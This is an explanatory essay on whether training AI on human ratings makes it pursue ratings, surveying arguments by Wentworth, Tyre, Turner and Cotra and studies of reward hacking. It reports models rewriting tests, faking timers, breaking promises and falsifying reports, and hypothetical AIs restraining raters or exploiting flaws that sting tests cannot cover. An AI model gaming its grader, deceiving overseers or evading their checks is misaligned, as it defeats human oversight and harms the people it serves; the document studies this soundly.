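An AI that keeps building suits when it could simply fill a database must have acquired that goal somewhere. Wentworth thinks that training on ratings would give it one. His argument in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* comes down to five steps:

1. The AI forms a concept of the intended outcome and another of the rating process.
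2. During training, the ratings sometimes disagree with the intended outcome.
3. Where they disagree, an AI that pursues high ratings earns more reward than one that pursues the intended outcome.
4. Training therefore makes the rating process, as the AI represents it, the target of the AI's planning.
5. After training, the AI keeps this target and can act on it with far more power.

Step 3 is a claim about which of two possible AIs would score better, and step 4 is a claim about which of them training will produce. Most of the disagreement is about whether step 4 follows from step 3, though critics have questioned other steps too.

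### Does the AI have the two concepts?

Wentworth expects an AI to form roughly human concepts because they are useful for modelling the world. He notes that Yudkowsky would disagree and expect the AI to end up pursuing some alien concept. If Yudkowsky is right, the AI would be no safer, but the three cases would be poor predictions, because they assume an AI that thinks about raters, buttons and records more or less as people do.

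Tyre was less worried about an exact match. His own idea of happiness is fuzzy, so he thought many of the concepts an AI might form would fit it well enough. Wentworth answered with an example in which Alice asks for a "flurgle" and says it might be a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale. If Bob hands her a petunia, he may or may not have given her what she wants. Tyre replied that training on a huge number of examples is more like playing a million rounds of twenty questions than hearing a single meaningless word.

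This disagreement matters little. Wentworth thinks an AI that really pursued such a "pretty good" concept of happiness might turn out all right, but he doubts that training on ratings would make it pursue that concept.

### Raters who know everything

All-knowing raters would remove the advantage of pursuing ratings, but Wentworth pointed out that they would still leave the AI's target undetermined. Tyre asked how "happy humans" and "ratings indicating happy humans" could lead to different behaviour if the raters knew everything. Wentworth said they couldn't during training, but he expected the two targets to generalise differently afterwards. An all-knowing rater in a mechanical suit still presses thumbs-up, despite knowing exactly what is happening. Tyre agreed that this was not a minor problem, but thought it was a different one from biased ratings.

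He then suggested that raters might not need to know everything if they could find out whatever the AI knows, because the AI would then have no secrets to exploit. A complete solution to eliciting latent knowledge would give raters this ability.

Wentworth answered "maybe", because several problems would remain. The AI might never think about a harmful side effect, so reading its thoughts wouldn't reveal the harm. Training might even discourage such thoughts, since raters would mark down any plan in which they found one. Training might also strengthen a fixed habit that fools the raters without the AI representing the deception. For example, a robot could learn to push laundry to the left, which happens to be out of the camera's view, without ever thinking about the camera.

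With that much access, Wentworth would give up training on ratings. He would look for the part of the AI that searches for plans and point it at the right concept. The first step of his argument would then help developers, because the AI would already have a concept of a tidy flat that they could point the search at.

### Mistakes that training ignores and mistakes it learns

Zack Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the more hopeful Simplicia. Doomimir gives a short version of Wentworth's argument that, because raters will sometimes approve of actions that only look good, each adjustment pushes the AI towards "playing the training game". This means modelling the process that supplies the reinforcement and acting to satisfy it.

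Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with experiments on wrong labels. A network can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty unreliable labels for every correct one, as long as the right label is still slightly more common than any particular wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should lead to death when those labels led only to a small loss of performance.

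Her proviso gives part of the answer. Suppose the twenty unreliable labels are spread evenly over the ten digits. Each digit then gets two on average, and the one correct label brings the true digit up to three, so the most common answer is still right. But if raters always mark down a flat with medicines on a high shelf, thumbs-down is the most common label for such flats, and more data from the same raters won't correct the error.

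That answers only half of her question. A network that only copied this mistake would leave medicines in low drawers but otherwise tidy well, which is the small loss she expects. To end up with raters in suits, the AI would have to explain the mistakes with a model of the raters and then use that model to plan.

Doomimir thinks powerful systems trained on ratings will pursue ratings. In his view, anything that does powerful cognitive work must search for plans and have something like a slot for a goal. An AI trained on ratings may well contain a model of a nice person, because that helps it predict what the raters will like, but he sees no reason for that model to determine the AI's goals. He says that would be like a person's beliefs about what their boss wants taking over the person's brain. Simplicia objects that this assumes a planner existed before training began. She says a language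 model is itself the model, rather than an agent that has one.

She also gives an example in which training produced what the designers wanted. Researchers trained a small network on some of the addition problems in clock arithmetic, where nine plus five makes two on a twelve-hour dial. The network learned a general method and solved problems it had never seen, although countless other rules would have fitted the training data. Doomimir accepts this for arithmetic but denies that it will work for goodness. The answer key also had no mistakes, so the example is more relevant to the all-knowing raters, whose verdicts leave the choice of target open, than to raters with predictable faults.

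### Reward as something that shapes habits

Alex Turner disputes the move from step 3 to step 4 in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can have only one. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because a reward changes the agent but need not be something the agent wants.

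In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot for picking up rubbish. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as "if there is rubbish in the middle of the view, grab it". If none of those computations involved the button, the press doesn't give the robot an interest in buttons. The robot may later learn what the button does. It can then foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button more often, but nothing in its history gives it a reason to want that. A robot that cares about clearing rubbish has a reason to avoid the button, because that training would lead it to clear less.

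Turner asks why a young agent would think "putting this away will lead to reward". If it were working in a blue room, it could just as easily think "putting this away will lead to a blue wall".

A common reply is that training selects agents for high reward. Turner answers that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet few people make that their aim. Training also favours pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours pursuing red objects exactly as much as pursuing reward.

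This last point doesn't apply to Wentworth's third step, which concerns the episodes in which the rewarded outcome differs from the intended one. In the earlier example, raters made a predictable mistake in 20 episodes out of 1,000, and a robot that pursued ratings gained a thumbs-up in each of them, so the selection is no longer equal. But Turner's account of what an update does still applies, so those 20 episodes strengthen thoughts about ratings only if the robot was having such thoughts at the time. If it wasn't, it may learn only to leave medicines in drawers.

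Turner also applies a familiar worry about alignment to reward. If nobody knows how to make an AI care about something they choose, nobody knows how to make it care about reward either. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that a trained agent wants its reward. It is weaker against Wentworth, who doesn't assume that anyone is trying to produce an AI that cares about ratings.

Turner later added that the essay is limited to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without teaching it to plan with a model of the world. He said that some other algorithm might produce reward optimizers, and that he hadn't yet analysed agents that start out as pretrained language models, which are now the most important kind.

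Turner returned to that gap in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent's main values form early, before it knows that reward exists. Language models have read about reward before their reinforcement learning starts, so they may have thoughts about it from the beginning, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner no longer endorses the earlier argument and now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

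### The penalty for straying from the starting model

An optimist like Simplicia can also point to a penalty that developers often use when they train a language model on ratings. They start with a model that has learned to imitate human writing, and they subtract reward when the trained model's answers differ too much from the starting model's. People seldom threaten or bribe whoever is reading their work, so the starting model seldom does either, and the penalty makes training less likely to make threats and bribes common.

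The size of the effect depends heavily on the strength of the penalty. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, let $r(y)$ be the answer's reward, and let $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. In the usual version, the best balance between reward and penalty is

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model offers the rater a bribe once in a million answers, and a bribe earns one point more than any other answer. With $\beta=0.5$, the trained model offers a bribe about seven times in a million. With $\beta=0.1$ it offers one in about 2.2% of answers, and with $\beta=0.05$ in 99.8%.

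Now suppose flattery earns the same extra point, but the starting model already flatters in 10% of its answers. Even with $\beta=0.5$, the strongest penalty of the three, the share of flattering answers rises to 45%. The penalty is therefore much better at preventing unusual behaviour than at limiting common human behaviour. Imitating human writing may even help a model exploit its raters, because that writing contains a lot about how people fool each other.

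The formula also covers only the situations that come up in training, which is a serious gap for the three cases. It limits how far the model's answers can drift in those situations, but a small drift there doesn't guarantee a small change in what the model would do with new powers.

### Aversions that form first

Tyre's own objection was about the order in which an AI learns things. He supposed that early in training it has no clear model of the rating process, so the ratings shape it bit by bit. Raters mark down plans that hurt people, and the AI develops an aversion to hurting people. Later it works out where the ratings come from, but Tyre saw no reason why the simple aversion should have disappeared by then.

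This protects people only if the aversion generalises by the right amount. If it generalises too little, the AI might learn never to stab people with pine-handled knives but still be willing to use birch-handled ones. If it generalises well, the AI learns a broad rule against violating people's bodies from examples of stabbing, shooting and freezing them. But if it generalises too far, the AI may notice that the raters' disapproval explains every example and come to care only about their verdict. Tyre admitted that his hopes depended on the AI stopping somewhere in the middle.

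He thought that the AI might help with this. Once it understands its training, it has a reason to protect the values it already has. It could predict the raters' mistakes and conform to them, so that training didn't change its aversion to hurting people. After deployment it might hack the rating process but still refuse to hurt anyone, which would rule out the suits but not the forged database. Tyre remarked that he seemed to have talked himself into a bizarre scenario.

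Wentworth replied that a mind can work in two ways. It can have built-in urges that usually lead to useful behaviour, or it can search for plans using a model of the world and a concept of its goal. His rough claim is that an AI is general only to the extent that it works in the second way. People have many urges, but he considers people a poor guide to general AI because they are barely general enough to have taken over the world. If they had been more general, they would have done it earlier.

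An AI could go well past that level during training, and it would then rely on urges much less than people do. Wentworth made an exception for an AI whose sudden gain in ability comes after training, for example because someone finds better prompts for a program that runs it as an agent. Such an AI might be barely general enough to improve itself, and could keep more of its early urges.

Tyre partly agreed. He thinks people care about their friends partly because constantly calculating their own advantage would take too much effort, and others would catch them at it. A mind with more computing power would need that shortcut less. But he found a hopeful example in the human desire for status. Evolution somehow gave people a concept of status that guides their plans even in careers no ancestor could have imagined. A target can thus keep much of its meaning in a world very unlike the one that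 produced it, though Tyre conceded that he might be defining the target after the fact to fit the outcome.

The status example can support either side, since an AI's concept of high ratings might last just as well. Wentworth's reply depends on the claim about generality, but that claim is a conjecture about future systems, and no experiment supports it. People can at least begin to use existing models to test whether the pursuit of ratings displaces simpler habits.

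### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that aims to satisfy its users behaves the same as one that aims for a high score whenever the score rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by giving models false beliefs. The researchers made two copies of the same model. One came to believe that the grader (the automated process that scores answers in training) rewards a certain behaviour and that users or developers prefer the opposite. The other came to believe the reverse. The researchers call the model reward-seeking if its behaviour shifts between the copies to match what each copy believes the grader rewards.

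The researchers trained each copy on invented memos, news articles, textbooks and other documents, about 4,600 for each party's preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so that the model couldn't imitate an example. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not have worked, because capable models can recognise a test. One model said that it should side with the users because graders would reward that.

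Most of the behaviours were trivial choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. There were four parties: the grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little to a model, European Union law. The documents had to give the parties conflicting preferences because, in an early attempt where they described only one party, models inferred that the others would agree with it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership did too.

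Let $p$ be how often a model uses a certain style when it believes that the grader wants that style and the other party wants the opposite. Let $q$ be how often it uses the same style when it believes the reverse. The measure is the difference in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. The logarithm of the odds makes it easier to compare common habits with less common ones. A rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while a rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by only 1.4.

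Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weaker training. Their explanation is plausible because the original model already leaned towards the grader, but the result shows that a single reading can mislead.

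The researchers then examined four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader over each of the other three parties rose from the first stage to the last. Its preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later stages had learned more from the documents, and found that none accounted for the rise. The rise was clearest on the short Python tasks and on a test about keeping a promise, while results on some others were mixed.

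In the promise test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish its task without it. Here the documents set honesty against finishing the task. The model broke its promise this often:

| Stage of the run | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
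| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the 9% is the more striking result. Once the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it nearly always kept its word, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the opposite. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, a late model that had learned the first set of beliefs recalled that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, made the promise and broke it.

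A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. During training, the model's honesty came to depend more on the grader's wishes. The early model also broke its promise much more often before it read the documents, so neither test shows an early aversion to lying that wore away, which Tyre's objection might lead one to look for.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by rewriting the tests. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents mentioned none of the tricks these models had learned, so the training had probably taught them something broader.

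The evidence on rising reward-seeking comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. The documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and models didn't always recall them. A low reading on a new model could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the method has failed. The stages of o3 without safety training also differ from the model OpenAI released.

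The definition matters most for Wentworth's argument. It includes a model that pleases its grader only to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding modification, and it doesn't require the model to have any interest in controlling the grader. The results support part of step 4, that training can make a model act on its beliefs about what scores well. They don't show that a high score becomes a lasting goal, and the grader is a program that marks code, whereas Wentworth writes about human raters.

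### Models that want to solve the task

Turner, by contrast, argues in a later essay that nearly everything people call reward hacking in recent models is specification gaming, such as writing the expected answers into a program. He thinks his 2022 essay predicted the rarity of tampering in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge*. He puts it at 8 in about 33,000 trials. Anthropic reported 45 in 32,768, which is still a tiny fraction. But a model could pursue reward and still not tamper with the code, for example because it didn't notice the opportunity.

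Turner also warns against relying on models' written reasoning. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues share this caution, which is one reason they changed models' beliefs and observed their behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's work on its models' internal activations. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader mentioned in neither the prompt nor its written reasoning. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was evidently using that representation.

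Turner has said he would be proved wrong if a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chose getting the reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time when it could do only one, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 results don't meet this standard. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, at the expense of the task. But the test covered only one kind of conflict and measured whether the model kept its word, not whether it tried to influence the reward signal.

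A commenter on Turner's essay took an intermediate position: models like o3 seem to aim to "solve the task", but in a sense closer to what training rewarded than to what people meant, which can include tampering with tests. The commenter doubted that o3 would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thought that more training of this kind might make smarter models at least partly seek whatever training selects for. This view fits the o3 results fairly well, including the rise during the training run.

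Such a model might tamper with a test without pursuing a high stored score, so it matters where in the measurement channel its goal lies. Another commenter mentioned a model that was supposed to make a function faster and instead overwrote the timer to show zero. Someone replied that the timer is an input to the reward, like a camera. On that view, the model faked a reading, as an AI might in the snapshot case. Højmark and colleagues tested conflicts between the grader's wishes and those of other parties, but not conflicts between a good-looking result and the grader's verdict, or between the verdict and the stored record. Their results therefore can't show which of Wentworth's three cases a reward-seeking model would most resemble.

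## Whether penalising tampering in training would prevent it

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre objected to the restraint case because training would severely penalise an AI for locking simulated raters into thumbs-up suits. If an AI did this to real people, Tyre argued, its training must have failed.

Wentworth's reply accepts that training would penalise the suits. He disagrees about what the AI would learn from the penalty.

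### Simulated raters and actual raters

In Wentworth's story the AI has a detailed model of the process that trains it. If that process includes simulations, the AI's model includes them too, and represents the AI as being inside one. When it meets simulated raters and has the means to restrain them, it reasons as follows:

1. It could put these simulated people in suits.
2. The actual people who produce the actual ratings would then mark it down.
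3. It therefore leaves the simulated people alone.

The AI gets a good rating, so training strengthens the reasoning that produced it. After deployment the AI reasons in the same way about a different group of people:

1. It could put the actual raters in suits.
2. The actual ratings would then be excellent.
3. It therefore builds the suits.

The AI has the same target both times and makes no error either time. The penalty taught it to consider what the actual raters will press, which later leads it to use the suits.

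This differs from the more familiar story in which an AI behaves well during training so that people will release it. Wentworth points out that his version requires no deception, because the AI does whatever will get the best rating in both training and deployment. It requires no long-term planning either. An AI that cared only about the rating for its current task would behave the same way, and developers who searched its reasoning for a secret plan would not find one.

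The reply depends on three other assumptions. The AI must already plan for ratings, which is the disputed step in Wentworth's wider argument. It must be able to tell simulated raters from actual ones. Its target must also be the press itself, because a forced press would not help an AI whose target was the verdict a free person would give.

The promise test that Højmark and colleagues gave to a late version of o3 offers some support for Wentworth's story. The model kept or broke its word largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. A penalty for lying would look very effective on such a model as long as the model expected the grader to apply it. But the test didn't involve simulated and actual graders, so it supports only part of the story.

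The reply also applies to the database case, since the AI would leave a simulated database alone and fill the actual one. The snapshot case is different because it has no actual raters to seize. But developers can penalise a staged scene only if someone looks behind it. The AI might then model a hypothetical viewer who also looks behind the scene, but only where raters used to check.

### Three AIs that refuse the suits in training

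Tyre still felt that such penalties would give the AI at least some real aversion to violating people's bodies. He had admitted that the aversion would have to generalise beyond the penalised acts without turning into "do whatever the rating process rewards", a rule that also fits every training example.

Suppose three AIs have learned three different lessons from the same penalties:

| What the AI learned | Suits on simulated raters | A new kind of harm to simulated people that would speed up its task | Suits on the actual raters |
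| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A list of forbidden acts | Refuses | Goes ahead | Refuses |
| Respect for people's bodies | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Whatever the raters reward | Refuses | Refuses, because they would mark it down | Goes ahead |

Developers can identify the first AI by testing it on harms that they never penalised. The other two behave identically in every test where they expect a rater to be free to judge the result. They behave differently only once they can take away that freedom, and by then a bad rating comes too late to prevent the tampering.

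Tyre tried to work out why Wentworth might be right by treating each rating as evidence for one of two hypotheses, "respect people's bodies" and "do what the raters reward". He wondered whether every example would either favour the second hypothesis or be neutral. Suppose, for illustration, that the first hypothesis starts with odds of a million to one in its favour because it is simpler. Both hypotheses predict a penalty for the suits, so a thousand such penalties leave the odds unchanged. Now suppose the raters approve when a robot pins down a struggling man, because it looks like first aid on video. If each such mistake is ten times as likely under the second hypothesis, six of them make the odds even.

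On this picture, penalties for the suits can eliminate an AI that has no objection to them, but the developers can't learn from them why an AI objects. The picture's weak point is its assumption that training weighs hypotheses like an ideal statistician. According to Turner, a reward or penalty acts on whatever thoughts led to the action, so if the AI spared people because it disliked hurting them, its good rating would strengthen that dislike. Tyre said his intuitions were still not convinced.

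In his later summary, he argues that an AI with only narrow habits would be unsafe, because no list of habits covers every situation it might meet. The AI therefore has to use its own intelligence to generalise its motives. But a more intelligent AI is also better at discovering that the true explanation of its ratings is the rating process.

### The next strategy that nobody has penalised

An AI that learns only the list has what Tyre calls a "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. It avoids everything that training specifically discouraged and picks the best remaining way to get high ratings. If developers penalise suits, it might drug the raters. If they penalise drugs as well, it might threaten the raters' families.

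In experiments, models discouraged from one form of misbehaviour have already learned others, on a small scale. Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against a tampering detector, and the agent learned to move its blocks a little at a time. When Williams and colleagues stopped a chatbot from lying about failed bookings, it learned to talk users out of booking.

Developers can try adding penalties as new tricks appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a system called Dynalize that does this during training. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training with Dynalize could continue for longer and produced better answers than training with a reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the new tricks did not prevent further hacking. Dynalize can't penalise a trick before it has appeared. This matters little when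 the trick is a formulaic counselling reply, but if an AI restrains its raters at the first attempt, nobody will be able to add the penalty.

### Staged temptations

Cotra considered a more ambitious kind of training in her appendices for Cold Takes. Magma's engineers could let the imaginary model Alex believe it had found a way into the website where raters enter their scores and could change every score to the maximum. They would give it a large negative reward for trying, and a positive one for holding back or checking with a person. They could also use other models to help search for situations in which Alex was especially likely to misbehave.

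Cotra expects penalising tampering in training to help somewhat. Alex would learn that an apparent opportunity to tamper might be a "sting operation". Since it couldn't always recognise one, it would probably commit less fraud, theft and hacking, and would pass up some chances it could have taken without being caught.

Suppose Alex gives a probability $s$ to an opportunity being staged. It gains $g$ if the opportunity is real and loses $c$ if it is staged. Taking the opportunity then pays on average when

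$$(1-s)\,g > s\,c, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad s < \frac{g}{g+c}$$

If the penalty is ten times the gain, Alex should hold back whenever it thinks the chance of a trap is more than about 9%. If it thinks the chance is only one in a thousand, the penalty has to be more than 999 times the gain to deter it. When Wentworth's AI recognises its actual raters, it sees no chance of a trap ($s = 0$), so no penalty of this kind deters it.

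Cotra doubts that Magma could keep $s$ high. During training, Alex is likely to learn things that no person knows, as AlphaGo did about Go. It may then notice a flaw in Magma's computers that only someone with that knowledge could recognise. The engineers can't have planted a flaw they couldn't have understood, so Alex can exploit it without fear of a trap. The more research Alex does, the more such opportunities it should find. Cotra thinks people could rule them all out only by keeping up with everything Alex learns or by reading its intentions directly.

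Punishing Alex afterwards has a similar weakness. If engineers discover old tampering and change its reward to a large negative number, Cotra expects Alex to aim for the reward that stands after all revisions, and to avoid tampering only where someone could plausibly find it. Denison and colleagues' retraining against flattery reduced tampering without ending it, but this is a weak parallel because they didn't penalise the tampering itself.

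Cotra and Wentworth expect a penalty to change the AI's beliefs about what raters will reward, but not its wish for reward. A possible exception is Tyre's idea that an AI might conform to its ratings to protect a dislike of hurting people that it acquired early on. But an AI that had first acquired a worse aim could protect that aim in the same way, by behaving well.

Cotra does allow for a more targeted version, in which developers create situations that convince a model it could take control from people, and select against models that try. This would test the last column of the table above, provided the model believed the situation was real.

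### Telling agents to keep their results valid

Developers can also forbid cheating. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven coding agents that built predictive models from tables of data. Each task contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but failed on a second, hidden test. In one task, the data came from a fixed set of sources, such as users or devices. An agent could learn the general pattern, or it could take the shortcut of looking up the usual answer for each familiar source, which doesn't work for new sources.

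Half of the runs had an extra rule that warned against such shortcuts. Two language models judged whether each submitted solution was reward hacking:

| Agent | Without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
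| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Overall | 60.2% | 54.0% |

GPT-5.4 accounts for most of the improvement. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference either. The hacking rate was 55.6% without this step and 56.3% with it. Six of the seven agents noticed the shortcut in most of their hacked runs, but they didn't always see it as wrong. DeepSeek described it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacked runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1%.

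The percentages probably overstate deliberate cheating. The judges also counted ordinary modelling that happened to rely on the shortcut, and without the extra rule an agent might reasonably have thought it was allowed to look up a familiar user. Still, agents that can recognise a shortcut often use it even after a warning, so a written rule gives Tyre little of the protection he wants.

A rule against tampering that carries no penalty may have little effect when the score rewards breaking it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four models on programming problems with a grader that had known flaws. Their prompts described the flaws and ranged from asking the model to exploit them to forbidding it. The prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking, but every model still learned to hack because the grader kept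 rewarding it. Studies cited by Hu and colleagues also suggest that penalties can make misbehaviour harder to see, because models may learn to conceal it.

### Penalties that change the reward

Penalties that lower the reward itself do better. *Countdown-Code* (2026) subtracted a fixed amount from the reward whenever it detected a hack during training, and the model's real performance then recovered and kept improving. The effect carried over to other coding tests. As the penalty grew, one model's hacking rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

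This result is the best support here for Tyre, because the model learned more than a ban on particular acts in particular problems. But it doesn't distinguish between the second and third rows of the table, because a model that had learned what graders dislike could also hack less on a new test. The method also requires knowing when a hack has occurred, and Wentworth's raters may not know this.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave small language models permission to rewrite the tests for their own programs. At first the models wrote new tests that their own code failed, so they received little reward and went back to trying to solve the problems. The problems were hard, so this brought little reward too. After about 25 training steps, the models began tampering again in a simpler way, replacing the tests with code that just printed messages. The early failures had discouraged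 one way of tampering, but the models still had an incentive to find another. They returned to tampering sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards training.

Wu and Tang then looked for a sign of shortcut-taking in the models' activations. They wrote pairs of similar sentences on subjects other than programming, in which one sentence favoured an illegitimate shortcut and the other didn't. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence gave a "shortcut" direction, and test-rewriting answers scored high along it. For an answer whose score is $z$ standard deviations above the average for its group, the more successful version of their method changes the reward $r$ to

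$$r' = r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A successful hack normally earns 3.5, and an honest program that runs but fails the tests earns 0.5. With $z=1$ and $\alpha=1$, the hack still earns about 0.94, so it beats honest failure. With $\alpha=2$ it earns about −1.6. This may be why the hacking rate of one model, Phi-4-mini, fell from 84.0% to 24.9% when Wu and Tang raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2.

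| Training of Phi-4-mini with access to the tests | Hacking rate | New problems solved honestly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Penalty when another language model suspects a hack | 31.6% | 8.1% |
| Penalty based on the shortcut direction, $\alpha=2$ | 24.9% | 12.0% |

Both penalties greatly reduced tampering, but a model that still tampers in a quarter of its attempts would put Wentworth's raters at risk. Wu and Tang wrote that denying the model access to its tests is simpler in practice, and they allowed access only to study tampering.

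A penalty on activations might still answer part of Wentworth's reply, which depends on training rewarding the wrong reason for good behaviour. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measures a model's prediction of the imperfect reward separately from its judgement of whether a solution is correct. Across successive stages of training, these measurements, together with a measurement of the model's reasoning about exploits, predicted misalignment on tasks outside the training domain. If such measurements are reliable, developers might notice a model that spares people only because it predicts a bad mark for harming them. They would need to be careful about penalising the model based on these measurements, because it could learn to make the same prediction in a form that the measurements missed.

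### Permission instead of punishment

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) examines what else a model learns when training rewards it for cheating. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the findings. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with their developers' aims. The most reliable remedy Anthropic tested was "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt describes reward hacking as acceptable. Models trained this way still hack, but they don't develop the broader misbehaviour.

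Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. They then gave the model opportunities to misbehave in other situations, such as using blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being introduced, or framing a colleague. Five ordinary training runs that learned to hack scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on their scale of misalignment. Runs with prompts such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" scored close to models that had never learned to hack. But the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts in its own replication, so the remedy may depend on the model or the set-up.

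Where it works, the remedy supports Tyre's view of how models generalise. A hack earns the same reward with or without permission, so if the model learned only to do what the grader rewards, it is hard to see why permission to cheat on a test would make it less likely to blackmail someone. The model seems to learn something closer to a human moral category, in which someone who cheats without permission is more likely to do other bad things.

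But this kind of generalisation helps people only if training rewards the right behaviour. If raters penalise most tampering but miss some, training still rewards the model for what they missed, and the model may learn from those rewards that it is the sort of system that cheats. Wentworth expects raters to miss a good deal of it.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether earlier training could control what the model learned later. Before the programming tasks, they trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then defended this view when answering questions and in debates. Yet after it learned to hack, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the ordinary runs.

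Another set of documents linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, a connection the original model didn't seem to make. After the model learned to hack, it judged actions this way more often. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents on this scale can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. An early lesson that tampering is wrong would be consistent with most of what a model has already read, so it might last better than the lesson they tried to teach, though their experiment did not test this.

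## What the cases show about ratings as a proxy for judgement

A penalty in training can only discourage what the ratings mark as bad, so it inherits whatever is wrong with the ratings. A rating combines four things that usually agree:

- what is good for people ($G$)
- what they would judge to be good with full information ($F$)
- what they judge to be good from what they see ($S$)
- the verdict that the software records ($R$)

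If one scale could measure all four, the total error of a rating would be the sum of three gaps:

$$R-G=(R-S)+(S-F)+(F-G)$$

In everyday use, the gaps may be small or partly cancel out. But an AI optimizing for a high $R$ gains by widening any of them, and will favor whichever is easiest to widen.

| Gap | In the tidy flat | Case that widens it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $R-S$ | The rater dislikes the picture, but the database shows a thumbs-up | Restraint case, database case |
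| $S-F$ | The rater likes the picture, but would object to the laundry behind the sofa | Snapshot case |
| $F-G$ | The owner knows every fact and approves, but will be unhappy living there | None |

In the restraint case, the raters may understand their situation perfectly, so $S$ and $F$ are both terrible while $R$ is as high as it can be. In the snapshot case, $R$ plays no role, because the AI seeks a good verdict from a viewer who may not exist. A secure database would narrow the gap between $R$ and $S$, and more cameras would narrow the gap between $S$ and $F$, but neither would help people who are wrong about their own good.

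### Gaps that need no tampering

Before he describes the three cases, Wentworth argues in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* that ratings are already a terrible proxy for what people want. He starts with a textbook he recalls, *Well-Being: The Foundations of Hedonic Psychology*, which spends its first five chapters on how anyone can know who is happy. He took from it that different measures of happiness don't agree very well. How happy people feel during an activity doesn't match how happy they expected to be or later remember being.

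His example is a day at a theme park. Waiting in line takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of what he remembers. Suppose he would rate the lines 2 out of 10 and the rides 9. The day scores 2.35 when weighted by time and 6.9 when weighted by memory. A park that tried to maximise visitors' ratings on the way out would build a more exciting roller coaster before shortening the lines.

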